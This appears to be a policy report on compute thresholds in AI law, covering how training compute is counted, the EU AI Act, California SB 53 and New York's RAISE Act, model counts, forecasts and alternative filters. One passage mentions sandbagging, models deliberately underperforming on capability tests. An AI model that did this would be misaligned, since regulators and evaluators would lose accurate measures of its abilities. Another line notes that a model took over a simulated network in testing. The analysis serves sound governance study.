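The largest total is about 800 times the smallest. The first total shows a regulator how much compute the next developer would need if the text already existed, and the last includes the compute behind everything the student learned. But if 100 students learned from the same teacher, adding the teacher's full training compute to each would count one training run 100 times. Epoch AI raises this question for synthetic data but doesn't answer it.

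The problem already affects published figures. The Decoder reports that Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 10^20 FLOP for its reasoning phase, but relied heavily on training data generated by other AI systems. Comparing that figure with the one for the reasoning phase of a model like o3 is therefore weak evidence of which developer had the more efficient method.

A model can also generate its own training data. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play Go, started with an untrained network. A search guided by the network found better moves than the network produced alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search selected, and repeated the cycle with the improved network. Ord describes this as amplification followed by distillation.

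After 40 days of playing against itself, AlphaGo Zero had an estimated rating of 5,185 with search, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, the final network was rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional. Training had built much of the benefit of extra inference into the network itself. Ord thinks developers might improve language models in the same way, but is not sure it would work. Many language tasks lack a measure of success as clear as winning a game of Go.

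### What should count as training compute

The EU's AI Act applies its threshold to the "cumulative" compute used for training. Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the Act, includes activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, but doesn't settle how to count each method. Erben and colleagues propose counting all computation that contributes directly to changes in the final model's parameters. In doubtful cases, they would count computation that either updates those parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

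Generating one move in AlphaGo Zero's training games took about 5.4×10^13 FLOP, while training the network on that move took 10^11 FLOP. Counting only the parameter updates would therefore leave out more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues also count the compute used to generate the games, because the games depended on the network's state at the time and would be much less useful for training a different model.

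They would exclude ordinary synthetic data from the count, because other developers can reuse it and auditors would find it hard to trace. But they acknowledge that Recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities that enhance capabilities. For distillation with soft labels, they would count the compute used to produce the labels, but not the compute used to train the teacher model.

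In the Llama example, the student's training would count as 4.8×10^22 FLOP if it learned from finished text and 8.6×10^23 FLOP if it learned from soft labels for the same number of tokens, an 18-fold difference even though the two methods could produce similar models. The distinction is also not clear-cut, because a developer can store a fixed teacher's soft labels and sometimes reuse them for another student.

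If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into a mixture-of-experts model, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model's compute, 10^25 FLOP, rather than the total of 10^26. They reason that the combination mostly uses abilities its parts already have. When a developer merges the parameters of several models into one, Erben and colleagues would count the compute for any shared original model once and add the compute spent on each specialised version.

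They would also leave out experiments and abandoned training runs. This can exclude a lot of compute, since Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* says most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. GPT-5 may have taken more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 if experiments and abandoned runs are counted. The exclusion makes sense for a measure of one model, because the lessons from an experiment can improve many later models.

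### Two ways to measure it

Developers can estimate the total from their hardware or from the size of the model and its data. The hardware-based method multiplies four quantities:

C = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × training time × share of peak speed achieved

Hardware utilization is usually between 20% and 60% for language models, so an outsider who knows every other quantity can still be wrong about training compute by a factor of three. The parameter-based method estimates training compute as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

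The hardware method counts all the work done on a developer's own chips, including searches and games of self-play that the simple rule would miss. But it can't easily separate operations that should count from those that shouldn't, and it misses work done on another company's chips. Results from the parameter method are easier to compare between models, but unusual designs need a different formula. For networks that store each parameter in a single bit, Erben and colleagues suggest that the formula's factor of 6 could fall to 0.16. But they derive 0.16 from energy use, so it doesn't measure the number of operations.

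Across 23 models, the two methods' estimates differed by an average factor of 1.4. Erben and colleagues would require both estimates and use their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which is about 18% above the lower estimate when the two differ by that factor. They round this up to 20% and propose that developers need not track minor operations in detail if these add up to less than 20% of the total.

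A 20% error in counting compute hardly matters when thresholds are a factor of ten apart, but a fifth of the compute can greatly affect capability. DeepSeek used about that share for the post-training that taught its R1 model to reason. Preference training for Tülu 405B, an openly documented model, took only about 5×10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the total, and raised its average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues recognise the problem and would let regulators ask for details of small operations that they consider risky.

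### When a modified model becomes a new one

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 FLOP for another general-purpose model.

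A third of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3×10^25 FLOP. Nvidia built Llama-Nemotron Ultra from that model and used about 10^23 FLOP for the reasoning phase, less than a hundredth of that third. The most compute-intensive method that Davidson and colleagues reviewed used about 10% of the original compute, also well below a third.

The rule spares small companies that adapt a model for their customers from taking on the original developer's duties. But it measures a modification's size, not its effect. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training could replace nine-tenths of a model's pre-training with a small fraction of the compute. A modification can therefore change a model's abilities considerably while staying far below the one-third threshold.

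### Governing models in use

None of these accounting rules covers the compute used to run a finished model. Ord points out that counting it toward the threshold would be awkward because the total would depend on how the model is used. The same model could be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI at the point of use. Ansari rates 15 of them as already having a technical basis in commercial products from major providers. This rating means only that the underlying technology exists, not that a regulator could rely on it. A second person rated seven of the 20 and gave five of them the same rating as Ansari.

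The results are much weaker against someone who doesn't cooperate. Ansari finds no mechanism adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself. Fine-tuning can remove restrictions built into a model, though controls on the platform around it may survive. Honest providers face practical problems too. A company renting out chips for large training runs deals with a few identifiable customers, while a company running a model receives huge numbers of small, often automated requests. Monitoring those requests also intrudes more on users' privacy.

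The ratings apply to commercial providers, so they don't cover people who run open-weight models on their own computers. Ord expects heavy inference to make these models less attractive, because each user has to pay for the extra compute. That cost would limit someone who wanted to run a model for millions of people much more than someone who needed the answer to one question.

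## Which laws use compute thresholds, and how many models do they catch?

Compute thresholds are now law in the European Union, California and South Korea, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, while the other three use a threshold of 10^26. Epoch AI estimates that 33 publicly known models had crossed the EU's threshold by mid-2025, but only two had crossed 10^26.

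| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers | Second condition | Who can change the number | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Reports to the federal government on training, security and red-team tests | None | Secretary of Commerce | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 | Documentation and copyright duties | Generates language, or images or video from text | European Commission, by revising its guidelines | In force |
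| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | Notification, risk assessment, testing, security, incident reports | Must be a general-purpose model; provider may object | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | In force; no reported change to the number |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties | State legislature | In force since January 2026 |
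| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties | State legislature | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 | Risk assessment, risk reduction, incident monitoring | How advanced and how risky the system is | Government, by decree | In force since January 2026 |

The table leaves out Illinois' SB 315, another state bill on frontier AI, because its final terms are unconfirmed.

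### Where the figure of 10^26 comes from

The 10^26-operation threshold comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which also set a lower threshold for biological models. The order required reporting of planned and current training runs, and of computing clusters able to do 10^20 operations per second. Such a cluster would need about 100,000 H100 chips and, at full speed, would reach 10^26 operations in less than 12 days. The 10^26 and 10^20 thresholds were defaults that the Secretary of Commerce could replace.

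President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The first known model above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, released the following month, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). No model known to exceed the order's general threshold was therefore released while the order was in force, although xAI was presumably training Grok 3 at the time. Biden's AI Diffusion Framework also used 10^26 FLOP as a threshold for export controls, but the Trump administration abandoned the framework in May 2025.

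California then put the figure into state law with SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A small company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model is probably not covered, because a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, that much compute.

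Every frontier developer in California must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If a developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, the developer must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as certain risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These larger developers must also summarise their risk assessments, including those for models they use only internally.

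From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but only the legislature can change it. The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

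### New York and South Korea

New York's law now follows California's closely. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition of a frontier model and the same revenue test. The version Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 instead applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. JD Supra, a legal news site, reports that it also covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute.

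Heim and Koessler put the price of 10^26 FLOP at about $70 million, so $5 million buys roughly 7×10^24 FLOP. The distillation clause would therefore have covered some models with about a fourteenth of the main threshold's compute. The amended definition omits that clause. The amendment also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their earlier level, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A developer now risks up to $1 million for its first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

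New York is still stricter than California in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical incident, and large developers must file a disclosure statement and help pay for the state office that oversees them. This office can also make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). From 2028, its yearly report can recommend changes to the law.

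Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree, so the government can change it without a new law. Developers of covered systems must assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life.

### How the EU decides that a model poses systemic risk

The EU first determines whether a model is general-purpose. This normally depends on the 10^23 FLOP guideline, which excludes most biological models. If a general-purpose model also poses systemic risk, its provider must test it for dangers, secure it, and report serious incidents, as Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* explains.

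A general-purpose model belongs to this stricter category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Developers plan large runs in advance, so the deadline can come before training ends.

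When it notifies the Commission, the provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that, exceptionally, the model's specific characteristics mean it doesn't pose systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the category. If a provider doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model if it discovers it by other means.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. The Commission can presume that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

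The Commission has to adopt a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, to change the 10^25 figure. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three. Article 51 requires any update to take account of better algorithms, which are a reason to lower the threshold, and more efficient hardware, which is a reason to raise it.

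The Commission gained the power to investigate providers of general-purpose models, order corrections and impose fines on 2 August 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The providers' duties had already applied for a year.

### Has the EU raised its threshold?

In July 2025, before the duties applied, independent experts who had helped draft the EU's code of practice for these models asked the Commission to raise the threshold, according to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025). They also wanted far more staff for the AI Office.

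In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold but not work on the criteria for systemic risk. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported this from an internal note that MLex had seen, and said the lower-priority work might still go ahead that year. The criteria would matter more if the Commission raised the threshold, because it would need them to designate any model that the new threshold no longer covered.

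A review doesn't oblige the Commission to change the threshold. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't promised an update, although experts and EU governments had asked for one. Tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the following months.

There is no sign that the threshold has changed since then. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the summary in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists later deadlines for high-risk systems, new bans and simpler paperwork for smaller firms, and doesn't mention compute. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) covered the latest work under the Act on 24 November and didn't mention a new threshold. A statement from the Commission would be stronger evidence, but a delegated act would have spent months under review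 by Parliament and the Council, and specialist reporters would probably have noticed.

### Why counts of models differ

Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP through mid-2025. Another 22 were probably below the threshold, but Epoch couldn't confidently rule them out. The 33 models came from 12 developers, with 19 from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so the EU would have far fewer companies than models to supervise.

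Epoch rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. Eight models have no numerical estimate, and Epoch includes them because of their performance and their developers' resources. For many others, Epoch estimated compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took 7.9×10^24 FLOP to train, but the method gave 1.5×10^25, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

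Six of the models have estimates between 1.0×10^25 and 1.2×10^25 FLOP, so a small overestimate could have put them on the list. Inflection-2.5's developer reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute, which is 8.4×10^24 FLOP using Epoch's figure for GPT-4. Epoch still listed the model at 1.0×10^25 FLOP, the amount the developer had reported for the older Inflection-2, because Inflection-2.5 performed better.

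Whether a model exceeds the 10^26 threshold can also depend on which estimate is used. Epoch puts two models above it, Grok 3 at 4.6×10^26 FLOP and Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5×10^26. It puts GPT-4.5 below it, at 6.4×10^25, but Hackenburg's group used an estimate of 2.1×10^26 in its persuasion study. California's law would apply to GPT-4.5 only if the higher estimate is right.

Counts also depend on how models are defined and which ones are included. Epoch treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek built R1 by further training V3. Its forecasts cover only "notable" models, such as those that are highly cited or widely used. This restriction makes little difference near the frontier but a large one at lower compute levels. In May 2025, Epoch knew of at least 324 models likely to be above 10^23 FLOP, of which 156 were notable. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* explains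 that totals also differ between its web pages because the data explorer leaves out models with no estimates to plot.

None of these counts shows how many models a law covers. A Chinese model that nobody offers in the EU could be on Epoch's list but outside the AI Act. But Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover some models that companies use only internally. These models may never appear in a public database.

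### Forecasts to 2028

In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would exceed each threshold. They started with the total compute available for AI and assumed it would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, with three times as much weight on the lower one. They assigned 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

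They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. Between 2017 and 2023, the models within a factor of ten of the year's largest used about 90% of all training compute, and those in the next tenfold range used about 9%. If this pattern holds, the number of new models above a threshold T in a given year is roughly

ln(M/T) / s

Here M is the compute of the largest training run and s is its share of all training compute that year. The formula simplifies their method but reproduces the main results. Their typical value for s is about 0.16, so a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run's compute catches 2.3/0.16, or about 14 new models a year. That number stays the same as the runs grow. With a fixed threshold, each fourfold increase in M raises the number of new models caught per year by about nine.

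The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The first three rows count all models released by the end of the year, and the last row counts only those released that year.

| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
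| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within tenfold of the largest run | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020–2023, and the true counts all fell within its 90% intervals. They call this considerable evidence for the forecasts, but it is weaker than that because they had fitted the method to data that included those years.

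Epoch separately forecasts a similar number, about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. That falls to about 10 if investment levels off and rises to about 80 if investment booms and spreads to more developers. By 2030, these scenarios range from 61 to 528 models, so a regulator planning that far ahead can't know whether it will need to examine dozens of models or hundreds.

### How the forecasts have held up

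The forecast for the EU's threshold looks about right so far. Epoch's count of 33 models in mid-2025 was already above the lower end of the range forecast for that December. A relative threshold, set at a tenth of the largest run's compute, would have caught far fewer. The largest run was Grok 3, which would have put the threshold at 4.6×10^25 FLOP. Epoch estimates that five models announced in the first half of 2025, including Grok 3, exceeded this, but it gives no numerical estimate for other new models on its list. This is compatible with a forecast of 7 to 25 models for the full year.

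Growth above 10^26 FLOP is harder to judge. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. Epoch also reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would have grown from Grok 3's 4.6×10^26 FLOP in February 2025 to about 6×10^27 by September 2026. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was two models above 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026. None are publicly known, though their forecast range included zero.

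Developers may have used their compute for things other than very large training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies spending heavily on experiments to find better training methods before they commit to such a run. It adds that Grok 4 was trained on a record amount of data but wasn't clearly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

OpenAI and Anthropic also haven't published the compute behind their recent frontier models, which may include the largest runs. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the number of models above 10^26 has reached the 12 to 38 that Kumar and Manning expected by the end of 2026. Regulators have more information, but much of it comes from the companies. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups point out that the EU's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare. They want the EU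 to be able to check those claims, including how much compute a provider used.

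## Do compute thresholds pick out the right models?

A compute threshold is a good filter if most of the models worth examining are above it and most of the others are below. Defenders and critics disagree about how well thresholds do this, partly because they worry about different dangers. Defenders mainly want to catch dangerous new abilities when they first appear, which they expect to be in the largest models. Critics worry more about harm that ordinary models already cause, or about small models soon gaining abilities that only large ones had before. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP works fairly well for catching new abilities but poorly for both of the critics' concerns.

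### What a regulator can know before training

Compute is one of the few things anyone can know about a model before it exists. Heim and Koessler make this central to their case for thresholds, as do Pistillo and colleagues (2025) in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. According to Erben and colleagues, estimates of compute are very uncertain three to twelve months ahead, when the developer is planning its data centres, but fairly reliable about one to three weeks before the main run, when it has settled the design and reserved the chips. A regulator can use this warning to prepare its tests or require protection against theft, but it can't learn much about the danger until there is a model to test.

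Sara Hooker, who headed the AI company Cohere's research lab, objects in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the rules don't specify which operations count, and she expects developers to exploit the gaps. Defenders of thresholds have changed their minds about what to count. In 2024, Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total and developers repeat it so often that measuring it each time would be a burden. A year later, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, proposed counting all computation that directly changes the final model's parameters. By then, DeepSeek had spent about a fifth of R1's compute on post-training.

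Cloud companies can partly check the compute a developer reports from how many chips it rented and for how long. But Erben and colleagues note that around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and that some cloud companies belong to the same firm as the developer. Honest estimates from two methods can also differ by a factor of two. A developer that used 1.8×10^25 FLOP could therefore report 9×10^24, just below the EU's threshold, and the discrepancy alone wouldn't prove fraud.

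The policy writer Dean Ball raises a different worry in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, which is that developers are learning to spread one training run over several data centres. If a law makes cloud companies identify only those customers who use more than a certain amount of compute, a developer can stay anonymous by dividing the run among three or four sites. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that a company is unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. Splitting a run also leaves its total compute unchanged, so the developer would still have to report it. Ball's scenario is mostly a problem with developers willing to break the law, and Ball thinks it unlikely that the most extreme version, in which millions of people lend their personal devices to a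 training run, will happen.

### Small models that beat large ones

Hooker mainly argues that the link between compute and risk is unstable, which makes current thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Better data and methods let small models outperform large ones. For example, Llama-3 8B easily beats Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. On a public leaderboard of open models, a growing number of models with more than 13 billion parameters scored below the best model under that size.

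Much of this evidence is about parameter counts, though, which are a poor stand-in for compute. Llama-3 8B has 8 billion parameters and BLOOM has 176 billion, yet Llama-3 8B took nearly twice as much compute to train. BLOOM was trained on about 366 billion tokens, which gives 3.9×10^23 FLOP by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. Llama-3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion, which gives 7.2×10^23.

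The Falcon example holds up. Falcon 180B was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and took about 3.8×10^24 FLOP, five times as much as the smaller model that beats it. But both models used less than 10^25 FLOP, so the EU's threshold treats them alike. Showing that the threshold sorts models badly requires pairs in which the weaker model is above it and the stronger one is below. Such pairs exist, as the test further down shows.

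Heim and Koessler answer that cutting compute weakens a model unless the developer's methods improve, and that methods improve gradually. This is a good reply to the objection that thresholds are easy to dodge. It doesn't help much with Hooker's point, because a regulator has to compare models built in different years by different developers using different methods.

Even a perfect measure of a model's ability would not fully measure its risk. Cohere's policy paper *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) points out that risk also depends on the training data, the safety work and the setting in which people use the model. Cohere sells language models, so it has an interest in the outcome. Heim and Koessler agree, and add that risk depends on how many people want to do harm and how well society can cope with them.

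### Two conclusions from the same uncertainty

Nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale, and both supporters and critics of compute thresholds cite this. Pistillo and colleagues point to GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero at arithmetic before performance rose well above chance at around 2×10^22 FLOP. They argue that if abilities can arrive this suddenly, regulators should look hardest at models larger than any before. Hooker argues that without such predictions, nobody can justify putting the threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and no government has tried to.

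Both arguments are sound, but they concern different things. Uncertainty is a reason to examine the largest models, whatever their size, but it doesn't support any particular compute threshold. A threshold is therefore easiest to defend as a way to identify the largest current models.

The two sides also choose different comparisons from other fields. Cohere mentions the birth weight below which doctors consider a baby at risk, and limits on obstacles near airports. In both cases, good evidence connects the measurement to the harm. Heim and Koessler mention American pollution rules, under which a certain concentration of a contaminant triggers a fuller study, and the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These rules resemble compute thresholds more closely because crossing the line leads to an investigation.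 But Cohere's comparison shows a real weakness in compute thresholds, because there is no record of disasters caused by models of different sizes like the records doctors have of what happened to babies of every weight.

### Fixed numbers get old

According to Ball, a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller companies as compute gets cheaper, but if the government raises the threshold to spare them, it misses the small models that have caught up with older large ones. Ball notes that models with 8 billion parameters matched GPT-4 on key benchmarks within 18 months of its release.

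Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that computation per dollar doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP that cost $7 million in 2024 would cost about $3.6 million in 2026 and $1.9 million in 2028.

A fixed threshold also becomes more cautious as training runs grow. In 2024, Heim and Koessler put models "at the frontier" between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and described a threshold between 10^24 and 10^25 as very cautious. The largest publicly known run has since reached about 5×10^26 FLOP, 50 times the EU's threshold of 10^25. If the frontier still means everything within a factor of ten of the largest run, it now starts at 5×10^25. By that definition, the EU's threshold has moved from Heim and Koessler's middle option to their very cautious one, though the law hasn't changed.

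Transformer suggests raising the threshold after each generation of models if tests find nothing dangerous. This is sensible while that condition holds, but the condition no longer holds for cyberattacks, because by 2026 AISI had watched Claude Mythos Preview take over a simulated company network. A regulator would have to decide whether to keep watching for new abilities or to track the existing one as smaller models acquire it. Transformer explicitly leaves that question aside.

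### Five models and the EU's threshold

A small test shows what the threshold of 10^25 FLOP does in practice. DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese open-weight model on which R1 is based, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37×10^9) × (14.8×10^12) ≈ 3.3×10^24 FLOP

The hardware is consistent with this. DeepSeek had 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second. At a third of that speed, the run would take 56 days, and DeepSeek reported that it took less than two months.

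Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, represents more recent open-weight models. It uses 32 billion parameters per token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's training compute, so the table uses Epoch AI's estimate. That estimate is consistent with reports that OpenAI used about 25,000 A100 chips, which would take about three months to do that much computation at a third of their full speed.

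| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to 10^25 | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 2.1×10^25 | 2.1 times | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8×10^25 | 3.8 times | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3×10^24 | 1/3 | No |
| Evo 2 (DNA) | February 2025 | 2.25×10^24 | 1/4.4 | No |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 3.0×10^24 | 1/3.4 | No |

All five are below the 10^26 FLOP threshold used in California, New York and South Korea. Open-weight models released since Kimi K2 may be above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A model with about 56 billion active parameters reaches that threshold when trained on 30 trillion tokens.

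Of the four general models, the threshold covers the two older ones but not the two newer ones, which are more capable than GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3 also used less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B and beat it on most of the tests in DeepSeek's own report. These comparisons support Hooker's argument.

How much it matters that a threshold misses some models depends on the danger it is meant to guard against. A regulator who wants early warning of new abilities loses little by missing DeepSeek-V3, because larger American models had reached a similar level months before, and examining those would have shown roughly what to expect. But the warning can be short. DeepSeek's R1 came out in January 2025, four months after OpenAI first released a reasoning model.

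The same misses are serious for someone worried about misuse, because anyone can download DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2 and remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, and the developer can't take the model back. Erben and colleagues answer Hooker's point about small models by noting that the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. Designation works adequately for a model that people use through its developer's website, but if the model is downloadable, designating it after release is too late to keep copies from spreading.

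The EU's threshold misses Evo 2 for a different reason, since it applies only to general-purpose models. Heim and Koessler doubt that a threshold would work for specialised biological tools. Scaling laws for these tools are not well established, data quality matters more, and they need about a hundredth of the compute, so a threshold low enough to include them would cover a great many laboratories. The compute thresholds that defenders consider practical therefore would not cover an expert's misuse of such a tool.

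Whether a model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP hardly matters for bias, leaks of private data or faked intimate images. Hooker points out that larger models produce more toxic text and memorise more of their training data, but that researchers see these effects in models far below the legal thresholds.

A list drawn up by experts for another purpose gives a second test. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Newsom had requested, named eight noteworthy frontier models as of March 2025. At least three were probably below 10^25 FLOP:

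- DeepSeek's R1 took about 4.1×10^24, if post-training made up a fifth of the total.
- Alibaba's QwQ-32B took about 3.5×10^24 before its reasoning training, assuming the same data as Qwen2.5-72B.
- Meta's Llama 3.3 has 70 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6.3×10^24.

The list has one model from each of eight companies, so it isn't a ranking of the eight best. But it suggests that a filter based on compute would miss a substantial share of the models experts had in mind when they wrote about the frontier.

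### Other ways to choose

Each alternative to training compute lacks at least one of its advantages. Heim and Koessler rated eleven possible measures on qualities such as their link to risk and how easy they are to measure or evade. They call the ratings, which reflect their own judgement, a first pass. Training compute scores "medium" for its link to risk and "high" for ease of measurement and resistance to evasion, while the scores for capability tests are nearly the reverse.

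| Filter | When a regulator can know | Cost of measuring | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | Weeks before training | Low | Misses efficient and specialised models |
| Capability tests | After some training | High if thorough | Results depend on how testers run them |
| Number of users | After release | Low for online services | Misses internal, stolen and downloaded models |
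| Developer's spending | Before training | Moderate | Misses small specialised developers |
| Composite index | When its last component is known | Depends on the components | Someone has to choose the weights |
| Moving compute threshold | Weeks before training, if announced in time | Low | Drops abilities as they spread |

**Capability tests** are a closer measure of danger than compute. But thorough tests need experts and a lot of time, and Transformer argues that requiring them for every new model would ruin startups. Based on Epoch AI's counts for mid-2025, testing every model above 10^23 FLOP instead of only those above 10^25 would have meant about ten times as many tests.

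Tests can also mismeasure a model's abilities. A developer can train a model to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and testers can miss an ability by asking in the wrong way. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores with two different harnesses shows how large such an error can be.

A cheap general benchmark could serve as a middle option between measuring compute and testing models thoroughly. Some versions of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, also covered models with abilities similar to those of models above the compute threshold. Transformer calls this clause "a bit of a fudge" but considers it acceptable in such a fast-moving field. The clause would probably have covered DeepSeek-V3, but it would also have left developers somewhat unsure whether the law applied to them.

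**The number of users** is a good guide to harms that grow with use, such as biased answers or accidents, but a bad guide to harms that take only one user, such as building a weapon. It also isn't available until after release, which is too late for dangers that start earlier, such as the theft of a model. And nobody can count the users of a model that people run on their own computers.

**Spending** thresholds can apply to one model or to a whole company. For one model, Erben and colleagues see little advantage over counting operations, since $7 million and 10^25 FLOP were roughly the same threshold. Agreeing on which costs to include, such as salaries or failed experiments, is also harder. A fixed spending threshold does allow more compute as computing gets cheaper. If computing gets cheaper by a factor of 1.35 a year, the threshold allows 4.5 times as much compute after five years.

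Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 to regulate the leading companies instead of individual models, and suggested spending on AI as a possible test of which companies to include. This would avoid most disputes about what counts as training. A company would be covered whether it spent its money on pre-training, reinforcement learning or experiments, and whether or not it released the result. Regulators would also have less to track, because there are far fewer of these companies than models.

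Developers that build capable models with few resources are again the problem. At $1.80 per chip-hour, the main training run for DeepSeek-V3 would cost about $5 million. DeepSeek's total spending was certainly higher, but a European or American regulator would have trouble finding out by how much. The Arc Institute, which built Evo 2, would probably be too small to be covered. California and New York already use a related test, a revenue condition of $500 million, which could miss a well-funded laboratory that has little to sell yet.

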